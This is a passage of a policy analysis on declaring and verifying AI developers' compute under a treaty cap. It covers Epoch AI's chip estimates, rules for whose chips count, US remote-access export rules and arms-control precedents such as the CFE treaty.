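OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its power capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In January, its chief financial officer reported in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that OpenAI's compute was 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. She did not specify whether these figures were for IT power or facility power.

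Epoch AI converted the 1.9 gigawatts into a number of chips in September 2026. Its model picks a random plausible value for each uncertain input, calculates the number of H100e, and repeats this many times. The estimate is the median result, and the interval covers the middle 90 per cent of results.

The calculation starts with an estimate of OpenAI's actual IT power. Epoch AI allows for rounding and for mistakes in OpenAI's own total. It gives a 90 per cent chance that the disclosed figure is IT power rather than total facility power, and in the other 10 per cent of cases it divides the figure by a PUE of 1.1 to 1.7. The median estimate is 1,950 megawatts, slightly above the disclosed figure because the allowance for mistakes is skewed upward. That skew is debatable, since Friar was arguing that more compute brings in more revenue and had little reason to understate the total.

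The next step is to guess which chips used the power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts of several years, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions have the same mix of chips that Nvidia sold at about that time. For example, suppose OpenAI added 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sold a million H100s at 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s at 1,000 watts each. Epoch AI would assign 60 megawatts to H100s and 40 to A100s. It also allows a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters for installation. With a longer delay, the estimate attributes more of the 2025 additions to H100-generation chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than newer chips.

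Finally, the model divides each chip's share of the power by the product of its server watts and the IT overhead, and adds up the results in H100e. The estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

The next table shows roughly how far each input would move the estimate if it alone varied across its 90 per cent range.

| Input | Central value | Range | Effect on H100e |
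|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding of the disclosed figure | 1,900 MW | ±34 MW | ±2% |
| IT or facility power | × 0.99 | × 0.73 to 1.05 | −26% to +6% |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's total | × 1.04 | × 0.90 to 1.20 | −13% to +15% |
| Installation delay, which sets the chip mix | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters | −17% to +16% |
| IT overhead beyond the servers | × 1.14 | × 1.00 to 1.35 | −16% to +14% |

The largest possible error comes from how one word is defined, and OpenAI could remove it by stating the definition in a sentence. A list of chip types would remove most of the error from the chip mix. The overhead and whether the total was reported honestly would still be uncertain, but an inspector could check both on site.

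Epoch AI thinks the 1.9 gigawatts is IT power because technology companies usually quote IT power, and because the other reading gives a "surprisingly low" total of just over a million H100e. The second reason is fair enough in research, but it means choosing an input partly by whether the answer looks right. A verifier that did the same could confirm whatever it already believed about a declarant.

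The assumption about Nvidia is also becoming outdated. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's deals for other chips had not reached significant scale in 2025. Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that by November 2026 the cloud company TensorWave had agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD's MI455X chips. An analyst can't tell from Nvidia's sales how much of a later gigawatt figure is AMD hardware.

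Gigawatt figures also do not always describe running chips. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that the company's total included 3 gigawatts it had contracted in the previous 90 days. An official who mistook all 10 gigawatts for operating IT power would estimate that OpenAI had about 9 million H100e.

### From dollars to chips

For a developer that rents its chips, the conversion is:

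H100e = annual rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI used this method for Anthropic at the end of 2024, when Epoch had no power figure. It estimated that Anthropic was then spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and paying $1.95 per H100e-hour, which gives 209,000 H100e, with an interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

Companies normally report neither input. Accounts give the total for a year, while a cap applies on a particular date. When spending is growing quickly, the rate in December can be far above the year's average, and Epoch AI has to assume how spending grew during the year. Prices vary with the chip, the length of the contract and the market. Rental surveys from August 2025 imply $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, well below the 2024 price, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that GPU-hour prices then rose by about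 30 per cent in 2026. An official who missed that rise would overestimate the number of chips a developer had newly rented by about 30 per cent.

For OpenAI, press reports put cloud spending at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI converted these and compared the results with its power model:

| Date | From power (90% interval) | From spending (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
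| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The medians for 2025 are 6 per cent apart, which Epoch AI calls "virtually identical". This agreement is evidence because the spending model uses neither the disclosed gigawatts nor the watts per chip. It also supports reading 1.9 gigawatts as IT power, since the alternative reading gives a total of just over a million, which would probably fall below the spending model's interval.

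But the medians for 2024 are 32 per cent apart, and nothing suggests that the methods improved that much in a year, so the close match in 2025 may be partly luck. The 2024 difference also affects estimates of growth. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold during 2025 by the power estimates and 3.2-fold by the spending estimates. Epoch AI prefers the power model because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at the end of each year, which avoids having to guess a December rate from an annual total.

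Cedar's $20 billion is harder to convert, because a company can buy chips as well as rent them. If Cedar had spent it all on renting chips at the 2025 prices, it would have rented an average of 1.4 to 1.8 million H100e over the year. For buyers, Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and the building and land another $12 billion. If Cedar had spent everything on servers and networks, it would have bought about 770 megawatts' worth, which is 530,000 H100e if the chips are H100s and 930,000 if they are GB200s.

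Cedar bought its chips, so the lower figures are closer. They still overstate that year's purchases, because some of the money paid rent for the hall. They may also be far too low for Cedar's total holdings, since they leave out chips it bought in earlier years.

### Anthropic's figure came from OpenAI

Epoch AI started from a figure of 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic at the end of 2025, which came from a memo OpenAI sent to its own investors, not from Anthropic. The memo described Anthropic as being on "a meaningfully smaller curve" (taekim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). Both companies were moving towards selling shares to the public (Quartz, 2026), so OpenAI had an obvious reason to choose a low number for its rival. Epoch AI allowed for this with a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

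Anthropic's chips are also more varied than OpenAI's. It uses Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so its whole fleet can't be estimated from Nvidia's sales alone. Epoch AI calculated that Google's TPUs deliver about 1,009 H100e per megawatt and the mix of Nvidia GPUs delivers 945. Because these figures are close, it grouped the two at 977 and treated Trainium2, at 754, separately.

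The estimate depends on how much of the power goes to Trainium2. Epoch AI's central value is 52 per cent, mainly because of Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana built for Anthropic. The campus held about 700,000 Trainium2s at the end of 2025 and had over 600 megawatts of IT power. At that share, the fleet averages about 865 H100e per megawatt and totals 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

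Raising the assumed Trainium2 share from 20 to 80 per cent lowers the estimate by 15 per cent, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e. Epoch AI concludes that the share matters little, which is true of this fleet because its Nvidia chips include many H100s that are no more efficient than Trainium2. The share would matter more in a newer fleet. At the same power, a fleet of only GB200s would have about 1.67 million H100e, and a fleet of only Trainium2s about 1.04 million. As developers retire their H100s, a declaration that gives power without chip types will become less informative if their non-Nvidia chips don't improve at the same pace as Nvidia's.

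Anthropic looks much smaller relative to OpenAI when measured by spending than by power. Press reports put its 2025 cloud bill at $6.8 billion, or 42 per cent of OpenAI's, but its power was 74 per cent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI offers several possible explanations. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, Trainium and TPU chips may be cheaper to rent, and Trainium2 needs more power than Nvidia's newest chips for the same arithmetic. The companies may also have counted different things.

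Anthropic's share prospectus has since strongly supported the timing explanation. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts its 2025 spending on compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives $2.33 billion for the first half. That leaves $5 billion for the second half, or $10 billion a year. The annual rate rose to nearly $18 billion in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic was spending about $14 billion a year at the end of 2025, 2025 prices imply 1.0 to 1.2 million H100e, close to the estimate from power. This calculation is rough, but it shows that much of the disagreement came from using a full year's total to estimate holdings on one day in December.

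The prospectus gives neither gigawatts nor the split between chip types, according to Tom's Hardware, so it can't replace the figure from OpenAI's memo.

### Declarations and cross-checks

Epoch AI's estimates for other developers show how much a stated chip count reduces uncertainty. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has stated how many chips it runs at its main data centres. Epoch AI estimates that it has 635,000 H100e, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000, so the top is about a third above the bottom. For OpenAI, where Epoch AI has a power figure but no chip count, the top is 75 per cent above the bottom. For Google DeepMind (1.58 million) and Meta Superintelligence Labs (996,000), the top is more than two and a half times the bottom, mostly because Epoch AI has to guess how much of the parent company's fleet each lab uses.

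Of the indirect measures, only IT power capacity looks good enough to serve as a declaration, and it would have to come with a date, a list of sites and the types of chip at each. But a company that can supply all that can also count its chips, so a treaty would gain little by accepting power instead. Power makes more sense if the cap itself is in gigawatts, because no conversion is needed. However, such a cap allows more compute as chips become more efficient. One gigawatt of IT power supports 688,000 H100e if the chips are H100s and 1.21 million H100e if they are GB200s.

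Facility power and metered electricity work better as cross-checks, and they are most useful for showing that a declaration is incomplete. A declared fleet of 260,000 GB200s can't draw much more than 540 megawatts of IT power. If the meters show 700 megawatts, the site contains something that the declaration left out. A reading of 400 megawatts proves very little, because the chips may have been idle.

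Outsiders can make a rougher check without access to the meters. Epoch AI estimates IT power from satellite images by identifying the cooling equipment and measuring its fans, and expects to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause large errors. The model at first gave an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Combining several kinds of evidence gives a better estimate. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. An estimate this precise could expose a company that declared only half of a site, but not one that left out a tenth.

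Spending should only be a cross-check, because the price of an H100e-hour changes too much and the same $20 billion can correspond to half a million H100e or nearly two million, depending on what the company bought. The main advantage of spending data is that companies prepare their accounts for investors and tax authorities, so they can't easily report lower spending just because a compute cap has come into force. A developer that declares a flat number of chips while its compute spending doubles would need to explain the discrepancy.

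## Deciding whose chips count

Suppose Birch replaces its 1.5-gigawatt figure with an exact list of every chip in its buildings. An official still can't compare the list with the limit, because some of the chips belong to Cedar and others do work for Alder. The treaty needs an inclusion rule to determine which chips belong in a declaration and whose total they count toward.

The most obvious rule is to count each chip toward its legal owner, using invoices and accounts as evidence, but ownership is easy to transfer. Alder, which owns 1.24 million H100e by the earlier estimate, could sell 300,000 of them to a bank and lease them back the same day. Its declared total would fall to 940,000, just under the limit, even though every chip stayed in place and kept running.

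Under a custody rule, chips count toward whoever runs the building they are in. Inspectors would like this rule, since a chip can only be in one building at a time. But Birch would then be responsible for Cedar's accelerators, which it may have no right to switch off.

Contracted use assigns each chip to whoever has rented it. This works well for leases of several years but less well for hourly rentals. A customer that uses 7.2 million H100-hours in a thirty-day month has used an average of 10,000 H100s, but it may have had 100,000 of them for three days.

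Under operational control, chips count as belonging to whoever decides which jobs they run. This usually gives the same answer as contracted use. The answers differ when a developer pays for machines that a partner operates, which happens quite often.

A parent-company test has to be combined with one of these rules. It adds together all the chips that a company's subsidiaries own, host, rent or control, so that a developer can't divide its fleet among ten affiliates and declare ten small totals.

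Different parties do hold these roles in practice. The AI Diffusion rule had to allow for data centres where one party owns the building, another guards it, a third owns the servers, a fourth handles digital security and a fifth can use the computing power, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

### What the choice does to real totals

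Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. These figures assign rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. Epoch AI's separate estimates of chip use, which supplied the OpenAI and Anthropic figures in the previous section, assign them to the developer renting them. The table compares the two sets of estimates for the end of 2025.

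| Company | H100e owned | H100e used by its frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | almost none | 1.74 million |
| Anthropic | almost none | 1.19 million |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | 4.98 million | 1.58 million |
| Meta (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | 2.31 million | 996,000 |

A cap of one million H100e on ownership would not restrict OpenAI or Anthropic, although both were using more than that. Google would be at five times the limit, partly because of chips it rents to Anthropic. If the cap applied to use instead, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would all be over it, and Meta's lab would be too close to the limit to tell.

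There are several defensible ways to count Google's chips. Epoch AI estimates that 69 per cent of the 4.98 million H100e Google owned, or 3.42 million, were up and running. Google has disclosed that its cloud business takes about half of its machine learning compute. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35 per cent of that half, since Google sells access to Gemini through its cloud, and for 57 per cent of the other half. DeepMind's models would then account for 46 per cent of the running fleet, or 1.58 million H100e.

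Google as a whole used more than DeepMind did, because it also runs AI for advertising, search, maps and other products. Adding all of the internal half to DeepMind's part of the cloud half gives about 2.3 million. So Google could truthfully declare 5.0, 3.4, 2.3 or 1.6 million H100e for the same day.

The lowest figure, for DeepMind alone, is also the least certain. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of Google's fleet at between one-third and two-thirds, and is unsure where frontier research ends and ordinary business begins. A cap on DeepMind alone would leave Google to draw that line. A cap on all of Google's own use would avoid the problem, but it would also count a lot of compute used for advertising software.

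Use and control look like the right basis for counting chips under a limit meant to restrain what a developer can train. Ownership looks close to useless for this purpose, and counting by it would even push developers that own their chips to rent instead. Ownership is still worth declaring, because five companies could own most of the world's stock, and each of them knows which large customers rent its chips.

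### Joint ventures and borrowed models

Epoch AI's ownership figures are carefully researched, but its method of attributing ownership wouldn't work as a legal rule. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the attribution is informal and meant to show which companies control the world's compute. Outside investors or data-centre developers may own part of the hardware through a joint venture or a special purpose vehicle (a company that exists only to hold one asset). Some of xAI's data centres have such an arrangement, and so will Hyperion, which Meta is building.

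A treaty would have to be stricter. Suppose a developer owns a fifth of a venture with 200,000 H100e and rents the whole site. Dividing the chips by shareholding gives the developer 40,000, while dividing them by use gives it all 200,000. Counting them in full for every shareholder would count the same chips several times. Use is again the better guide, since the other investors presumably want the rent and have no plans to train a model. For the same reason, chips taken as collateral would not count as the lender's, at least until it repossesses them.

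Custom chips pose a smaller attribution problem. Epoch AI has attributed every TPU to Google, which was reasonable while Google kept them all. It plans to revisit this because Broadcom, which helps make TPUs, intends to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

Chips are harder to assign when a partner owns them and the developer's models run on them. Customers can reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and Anthropic's through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The developer earns money from this computing, but it may not be able to take the chips back for research. Epoch AI thinks that including or excluding these chips could change a developer's total by 10 to 25 per cent.

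Its published totals follow each company's accounts, which treat these sales differently. Anthropic pays for the compute behind these sales and books all of the revenue, so its total of 1.19 million H100e includes that compute, which makes up roughly a tenth of it. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20 per cent of the revenue from Microsoft's sales and did not pay for the compute, so its total of 1.74 million H100e probably excludes that compute, which may have added as much as a quarter to the total.

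The published figures treat partner-run chips differently for the two companies, which makes the gap between them look smaller. On those figures, OpenAI had 1.46 times as much compute as Anthropic. Leaving out partner-run chips for both raises the ratio to about 1.6. Including them for both, at the top of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI, raises it to about 1.8, with OpenAI at nearly 2.2 million.

A revenue test would also have produced an odd result in April 2026, when OpenAI gave up its share of this revenue in a renegotiation with Microsoft. The chips would have left OpenAI's total on the day of signing, even though they went on running the same models. Control seems the sounder test. The chips belong in OpenAI's total if OpenAI can reassign them to training. If Microsoft decides what they do, they belong in Microsoft's total, with a separate line in OpenAI's declaration to keep them on record.

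### Owners against users

This example uses the same three invented companies. Alder owns 1.24 million H100e and rents another 300,000 from Birch. Birch owns 900,000, including those 300,000. Cedar owns 500,000, all in the hall it leases from Birch. The table shows thousands of H100e, with owners in the rows and users in the columns.

| | Used by Alder | Used by Birch | Used by Cedar | Total owned |
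|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned by Alder | 1,240 | 0 | 0 | 1,240 |
| Owned by Birch | 300 | 600 | 0 | 900 |
| Owned by Cedar | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Total used | 1,540 | 600 | 500 | 2,640 |

Every chip is in exactly one cell, so the owners' totals and the users' totals both add up to 2.64 million. Counting by custody would give the same sum, with 1.24 million for Alder, 1.4 million for Birch and none for Cedar. Birch would be over a limit of one million if chips were counted by custody, but under it if they were counted by ownership or use.

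The errors come from rules that mix the two views. If each company must declare the chips it owns *or* uses, Alder declares 1.54 million, Birch 900,000 and Cedar 500,000. The total is 2.94 million because the 300,000 rented chips are counted twice. If each declares only the chips it owns *and* uses, the total is 2.34 million because the rented chips are not counted. In general, the first rule overstates the world's stock by the number of chips that companies rent from each other, and the second understates it by the same number. Both errors are significant when a third or more of all chips are on lease.

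Requiring both views fixes this. Each company files what it owns, what it rents in and what it rents out, with the name of the other party to each contract. Two checks follow. For any one company,

used = owned + rented in − rented out

and across all companies, the amount rented in must equal the amount rented out. If Birch reports 300,000 H100e let to Alder, and Alder reports 200,000 rented from Birch, the verifier knows the size of the discrepancy and which contract to ask for.

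The same form also works for intermediaries. Microsoft rents some of its compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers, so a chip may have an owner, an intermediary and a user. The intermediary's two entries cancel, so the chip counts only toward the user's total.

But matching only finds disagreements between declarations. If Birch and Alder both leave out the lease, and Birch also leaves the chips out of what it owns, the columns still balance. Matching also fails if the landlord files nothing because its country has not joined the treaty. The tenant's declaration is then the only record, which is a good reason to make tenants declare even when their landlords already have.

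### The American rule on rented compute

The export rule of November 2026 also serves as a rule for which rented chips to count. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that before the rule took effect, companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimates that about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026 was rented abroad. For clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, it estimates a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute excludes this rented compute.

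The confusion came from a 2023 rule that restricted exports of chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, without specifying whether a chip in Malaysia with a Chinese tenant was "for" that tenant. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was outside its rules, because the seller ships nothing to the user. It now maintains that the 2023 wording always covered a data centre where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the compute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS is inviting companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. A treaty that leaves a word like "for" undefined is likely to cause the same argument, with no single agency to settle it.

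The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is more explicit. Its threshold of 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) applies to access by companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The exporter needs a licence only if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that provides such access.

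A Malaysian landlord with a Singaporean tenant needs a licence if the tenant's parent is in Beijing, regardless of who owns the chips. The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight note that it applies to a non-Chinese customer that uses the data centre to train models for a Chinese company, and that the parent test appears to consider control as well as ownership.

The rule also applies after export. If a data centre takes on a Chinese tenant years after buying its chips, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and whoever has the chips at that point must get a licence. Exporters have to obtain evidence of the data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. Shifting the burden of proof in this way would also be useful in a compute treaty, since only the data centre's operator can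 easily find out who its tenants are.

The rule would not cap a single developer's total compute, however, because the 12 million TPP threshold applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of twenty unconnected providers, 14,000 in all, and no provider would reach the threshold. A cap on the developer would have to add up its contracts with all providers.

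It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each company's access at a site or to all companies' access combined. National Law Review describes the threshold as access for "a company", while Holland & Knight refer to "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese tenants with 100 H100s each would exceed 760 together, though each would be far below it separately. Combining their access seems more natural for a rule about China as a whole, but a cap on developers would need to count each company separately.

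Some of the exclusions would not suit a cap either. ChinaTalk notes that the rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent compute in Virginia. The rule also exempts compute that only runs commercial recommendation systems if the exporter reports it, but applying this exemption requires telling one workload from another. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule, since Congress has not passed a bill that would have granted it.

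The rule does contain a fairly good declaration form, the supplier's monthly report. The rule requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies if the supplier files this report. It lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. With added columns for the chips' owner and the building's operator, it would give a verifier most of what they need to fill in the table of owners and users.

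### Separate lines for foreign plutonium

Governments have already used this kind of form for plutonium. In 1997, the five declared nuclear weapon states, together with Belgium, Germany, Japan and Switzerland, agreed to publish their civil plutonium holdings every year. The guidelines are in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1998), usually known as INFCIRC/549.

Each state first reports the unirradiated plutonium on its own territory, on four lines divided by location and form. Three more lines cover ownership and movement. One gives the part of the four-line total that belongs to foreign bodies. Another gives plutonium the state holds in other countries, which is not in the total. The last gives the part of the total that is in international shipment and has not yet reached the recipient.

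A reader can therefore get from location to ownership:

owned = on the territory − foreign-owned + held abroad

A state with 50 tonnes at home, 10 of them foreign-owned, and 20 tonnes of its own abroad owns 60 tonnes. The 50 and the 60 are equally valid figures, and the form allows for both. Its line for shipments keeps a cargo at sea from being left out of both countries' totals or counted in both.

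The form does not identify the foreign owners, so an analyst can compare one state's foreign-owned tonnes with other states' holdings abroad only in aggregate, and only if all the owners belong to the group of nine. A compute treaty could easily avoid this weakness by having states name the counterparty, as in the matching scheme above, so that analysts could check every pair of states.

The guidelines also leave out military plutonium until a government designates it as no longer needed for defence. This exemption does little harm when reporting is voluntary and there is no limit. Under a cap, participants would likely assign any excess to an exempt category, a problem that the negotiators of a treaty on conventional weapons discovered within days of signing it.

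### Soviet tanks behind the Urals and in the navy

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* limited tanks, artillery, armoured combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Twenty-two states signed it on 19 November 1990, the day after they exchanged detailed lists of their forces. According to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, American officials told President Bush that the Soviet figures were between 20,000 and 40,000 items too low.

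Geography was part of the explanation. The Soviet Union had moved more than 57,000 pieces of equipment out of the treaty area before the signing, much of it to depots east of the Urals, where no limit applied. The Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty* attributes the withdrawals partly to reductions Moscow had already promised and partly to a wish to avoid destroying the equipment. The number of sites and units open to inspection also fell, from about 1,500 to under 1,000.

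The other part was done on paper. The Soviet command had reassigned three army divisions to the naval infantry and created new coastal defence forces with 813 tanks of their own. Soviet diplomats argued that the treaty did not cover naval units, although the tanks had not changed and were still on land inside the treaty area. NATO countries replied that treaty equipment counted whichever organisation held it, and many of them, including the United States, suspended ratification.

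The dispute took seven months to settle. In its *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet government accepted that land-based equipment of the limited types would count "irrespective of assignment". It also undertook to reduce its holdings by the amount it had put in the two naval forces: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery. It further pledged to destroy or convert 14,500 items east of the Urals by the end of 1995. The Strategic Rocket Forces kept an exemption for up to 1,701 armoured personnel carriers but could hold no other treaty equipment.

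Both manoeuvres would be easier with chips. A tank in Siberia is a long train journey from Germany, but a developer in California can use a data centre in Malaysia almost as well as one next door. An inclusion rule for a compute cap therefore has to count chips by their user and its parent company, wherever the chips are. Reassignment could look as innocent as it did in 1990. For example, a developer might move 100,000 accelerators to a new defence subsidiary in the month before the first declaration. If governments insist on an exemption for military chips, it should follow the rocket forces' arrangement, with a fixed number of chips and a list of permitted types.

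Counting by territory can also make a state responsible for things it does not control. In the 1990s, Ukraine's total included 271 tanks belonging to Russian forces attached to the Black Sea Fleet in Crimea. The Jamestown Foundation reported that the tanks were officially Ukrainian under the treaty but really under Russian control, and that Ukraine had unsuccessfully asked Moscow to remove or destroy them. A country that hosts other people's data centres would be in much the same position under a national cap based on location.

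### Agreed inaccuracy and no agreement

A rule for awkward cases can be inaccurate and still work, as the ozone weights did. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The parties counted the warheads actually on board each missile, but they counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although an American B-52 can carry as many as twenty nuclear cruise missiles. Bombers do not normally have nuclear weapons loaded, so a true count would usually have been zero.

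A compute treaty could adopt similar conventions. It could count a rented chip entirely toward the tenant with the longest contract, even if the owner uses it at night, or count a joint venture's chips entirely toward the venture's largest user. These rules would attribute some computing power to the wrong party, but they would save years of argument.

Conventions for counting chips need more care than the bomber rule did. To exploit the discount on bombers, a country had to build more of them, which takes years and is hard to hide, whereas companies can rewrite leases in a week. If a treaty counted jointly used chips at half their value, companies would soon rewrite leases so that many more chips qualified. A convention should therefore move chips from one party's total to another's without ever reducing the sum.

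In the 2002 Moscow Treaty, the United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads by the end of 2012, but the treaty did not define which warheads counted. It referred to separate statements that the two presidents had made in 2001. The United States counted "operationally deployed" warheads, which left out those in storage. Russia never formally adopted that definition. Each government could honestly report that it was within the limit, but the two totals could not be meaningfully compared. Chip totals would have the same problem if developers declared them by the conventions of their own annual reports.

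### Spares, unsold stock and small hardware

Some chips are not in use. They may be spares, broken, or waiting for a building to get electricity. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned about 1.56 million H100e more than it had running, which is almost as much as DeepMind used. For Meta the difference was about 590,000 H100e.

A cap on capacity should probably count these chips in full. Otherwise a developer could unplug a data hall before each declaration and plug it back in afterwards. Honest companies need spares, but raising the limit slightly to allow for them would be simpler than judging which chips are really idle.

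If negotiators want an exemption anyway, the treaty on European forces had a workable one for equipment awaiting disposal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX* describes its conditions. A state could keep such equipment at no more than eight sites, all declared, and inspectors had to be able to tell it apart from anything else there. The treaty also limited how many items could await disposal at one time. The equivalent for chips would be a few named warehouses with a limit on how many chips they could hold.

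Unsold chips have no user, and Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out the stock that Nvidia and other manufacturers hold. A chip enters the figures when the manufacturer records the sale, which may be on delivery to a server assembler, some time before the final customer receives it. This is harmless in research, but under a cap a developer could leave 200,000 accelerators with a cooperative distributor and keep the right to collect them at a week's notice. Every chip should therefore be in somebody's declaration from the day it leaves the factory, with the manufacturer or distributor reporting it until the next holder signs for it. These companies wouldn't need a cap of their own, but their declarations should list any option to buy the chips they hold.

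Declarations need a lower limit. The plutonium guidelines exclude material used in gram quantities or as a sensing component in instruments. The nearest equivalent for compute is the gaming card. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, a third of an H100's. Individual gaming computers don't need to be registered, but 3,000 of these cards in a warehouse have the same total TPP as 1,000 H100s. If the cards were exempt by product name, somebody would have a reason to build that warehouse, so the exemption should depend on quantity.

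BIS has closed a related loophole. It often disregards a small American component inside a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster note that this allowance does not apply when a seller knows the chips inside a foreign-made server are going to a prohibited use. A compute cap should likewise count a chip the same way whether it arrives loose, on a board or inside a machine made by another company.

The quantity should also be a total for the whole company. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, which is a reasonable threshold for deciding which sites need an inspector. But if a holdings cap counted only the chips in larger clusters, a company with fifteen H100s in each of 5,000 separate offices could own 75,000 and declare none.

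## Bringing declarations to the same date

Alder's declaration gives its holdings as of 30 June, Cedar's covers a financial year that ended on 31 March, and the treaty's limit applies on 31 December. Even with agreed units and inclusion rules, an official has to bring every declaration to a single base date (the date the quantities refer to) before comparing them, because a fast-growing developer can double its compute in six months. The treaty also has to specify what must have happened to a chip by that date for it to count.

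### From order to operation

Suppose Alder orders a GB200 in February. The chip leaves the factory on 20 September, and Nvidia records the revenue on 25 September, when the chip reaches the company that assembles the server. The finished server arrives at Alder's data centre on 10 November. Technicians finish installing it on 20 December, and it runs its first job on 8 January. On 31 December, Alder could truthfully include the chip in a count of chips ordered, bought, received or installed, and leave it out of a count of chips in use.

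These gaps represent the chips that Google and Meta owned but had not yet put into operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI derived the numbers from an assumed delay between recorded sale and operation, with a median of about one quarter, and acknowledges that detailed evidence on the delays is lacking. The cloud company CoreWeave has disclosed an installation time of about three months, which it had cut to weeks by late 2025. In early 2025, many GB200s reportedly sat idle for months after delivery because their racks overheated. A verifier who applied one standard delay would have been wrong in both cases.

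An average delay can also mislead. Epoch AI gives the example of a fleet in which two-thirds of new chips wait in storage for a year and the rest start running almost at once. If the total stock quadruples every year, half of it is running at any time. The running chips are a third of today's stock plus two-thirds of last year's, which was a quarter of the size. An official who assumed that every chip waits a year would put the running share at a quarter.

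Accelerators on order are much further from operation. Nscale, a British company that builds data centres and rents out Nvidia chips, filed its first public prospectus in September 2026 ahead of a share sale in New York. ServerNews reports that a newer version of the prospectus lists 461,000 "active and contracted" accelerators, of which about 50,000 are active. Treating all 461,000 as hardware in place would overstate the total about ninefold.

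Some of those 461,000 accelerators may never exist. The contracts include agreements with Anthropic worth up to $44.6 billion, for which Nscale had no committed financing (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*). According to ServerNews, Anthropic may be able to cancel without liability if the hardware is late.

The count of active chips is a better guide, but it goes out of date quickly. Nscale had about 25,000 active chips on 31 August, and that number doubled within a few months. The larger total was growing too, from nearly 289,000 in August, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*.

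For a cap on holdings, delivery to the holder's site looks like the best event to use, because it can leave a signed receipt with serial numbers. The date of revenue depends on accounting rules and often on a middleman, and the declarant decides when to switch a chip on.

### Scaling an old total by growth

If an official has only an old total, the simplest correction assumes that the stock grew at a steady rate. When a stock multiplies by g every year, a figure that is m months old has to be multiplied by

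g^(m/12)

OpenAI's power capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, so g is 3.17 and the factor for six months is about 1.8. Measured in H100e, capacity grew faster, about 4.5-fold by Epoch AI's power-based estimates, because newer chips did more arithmetic per watt. The table gives the factors for both rates and for a stock that grows by 20 per cent a year.

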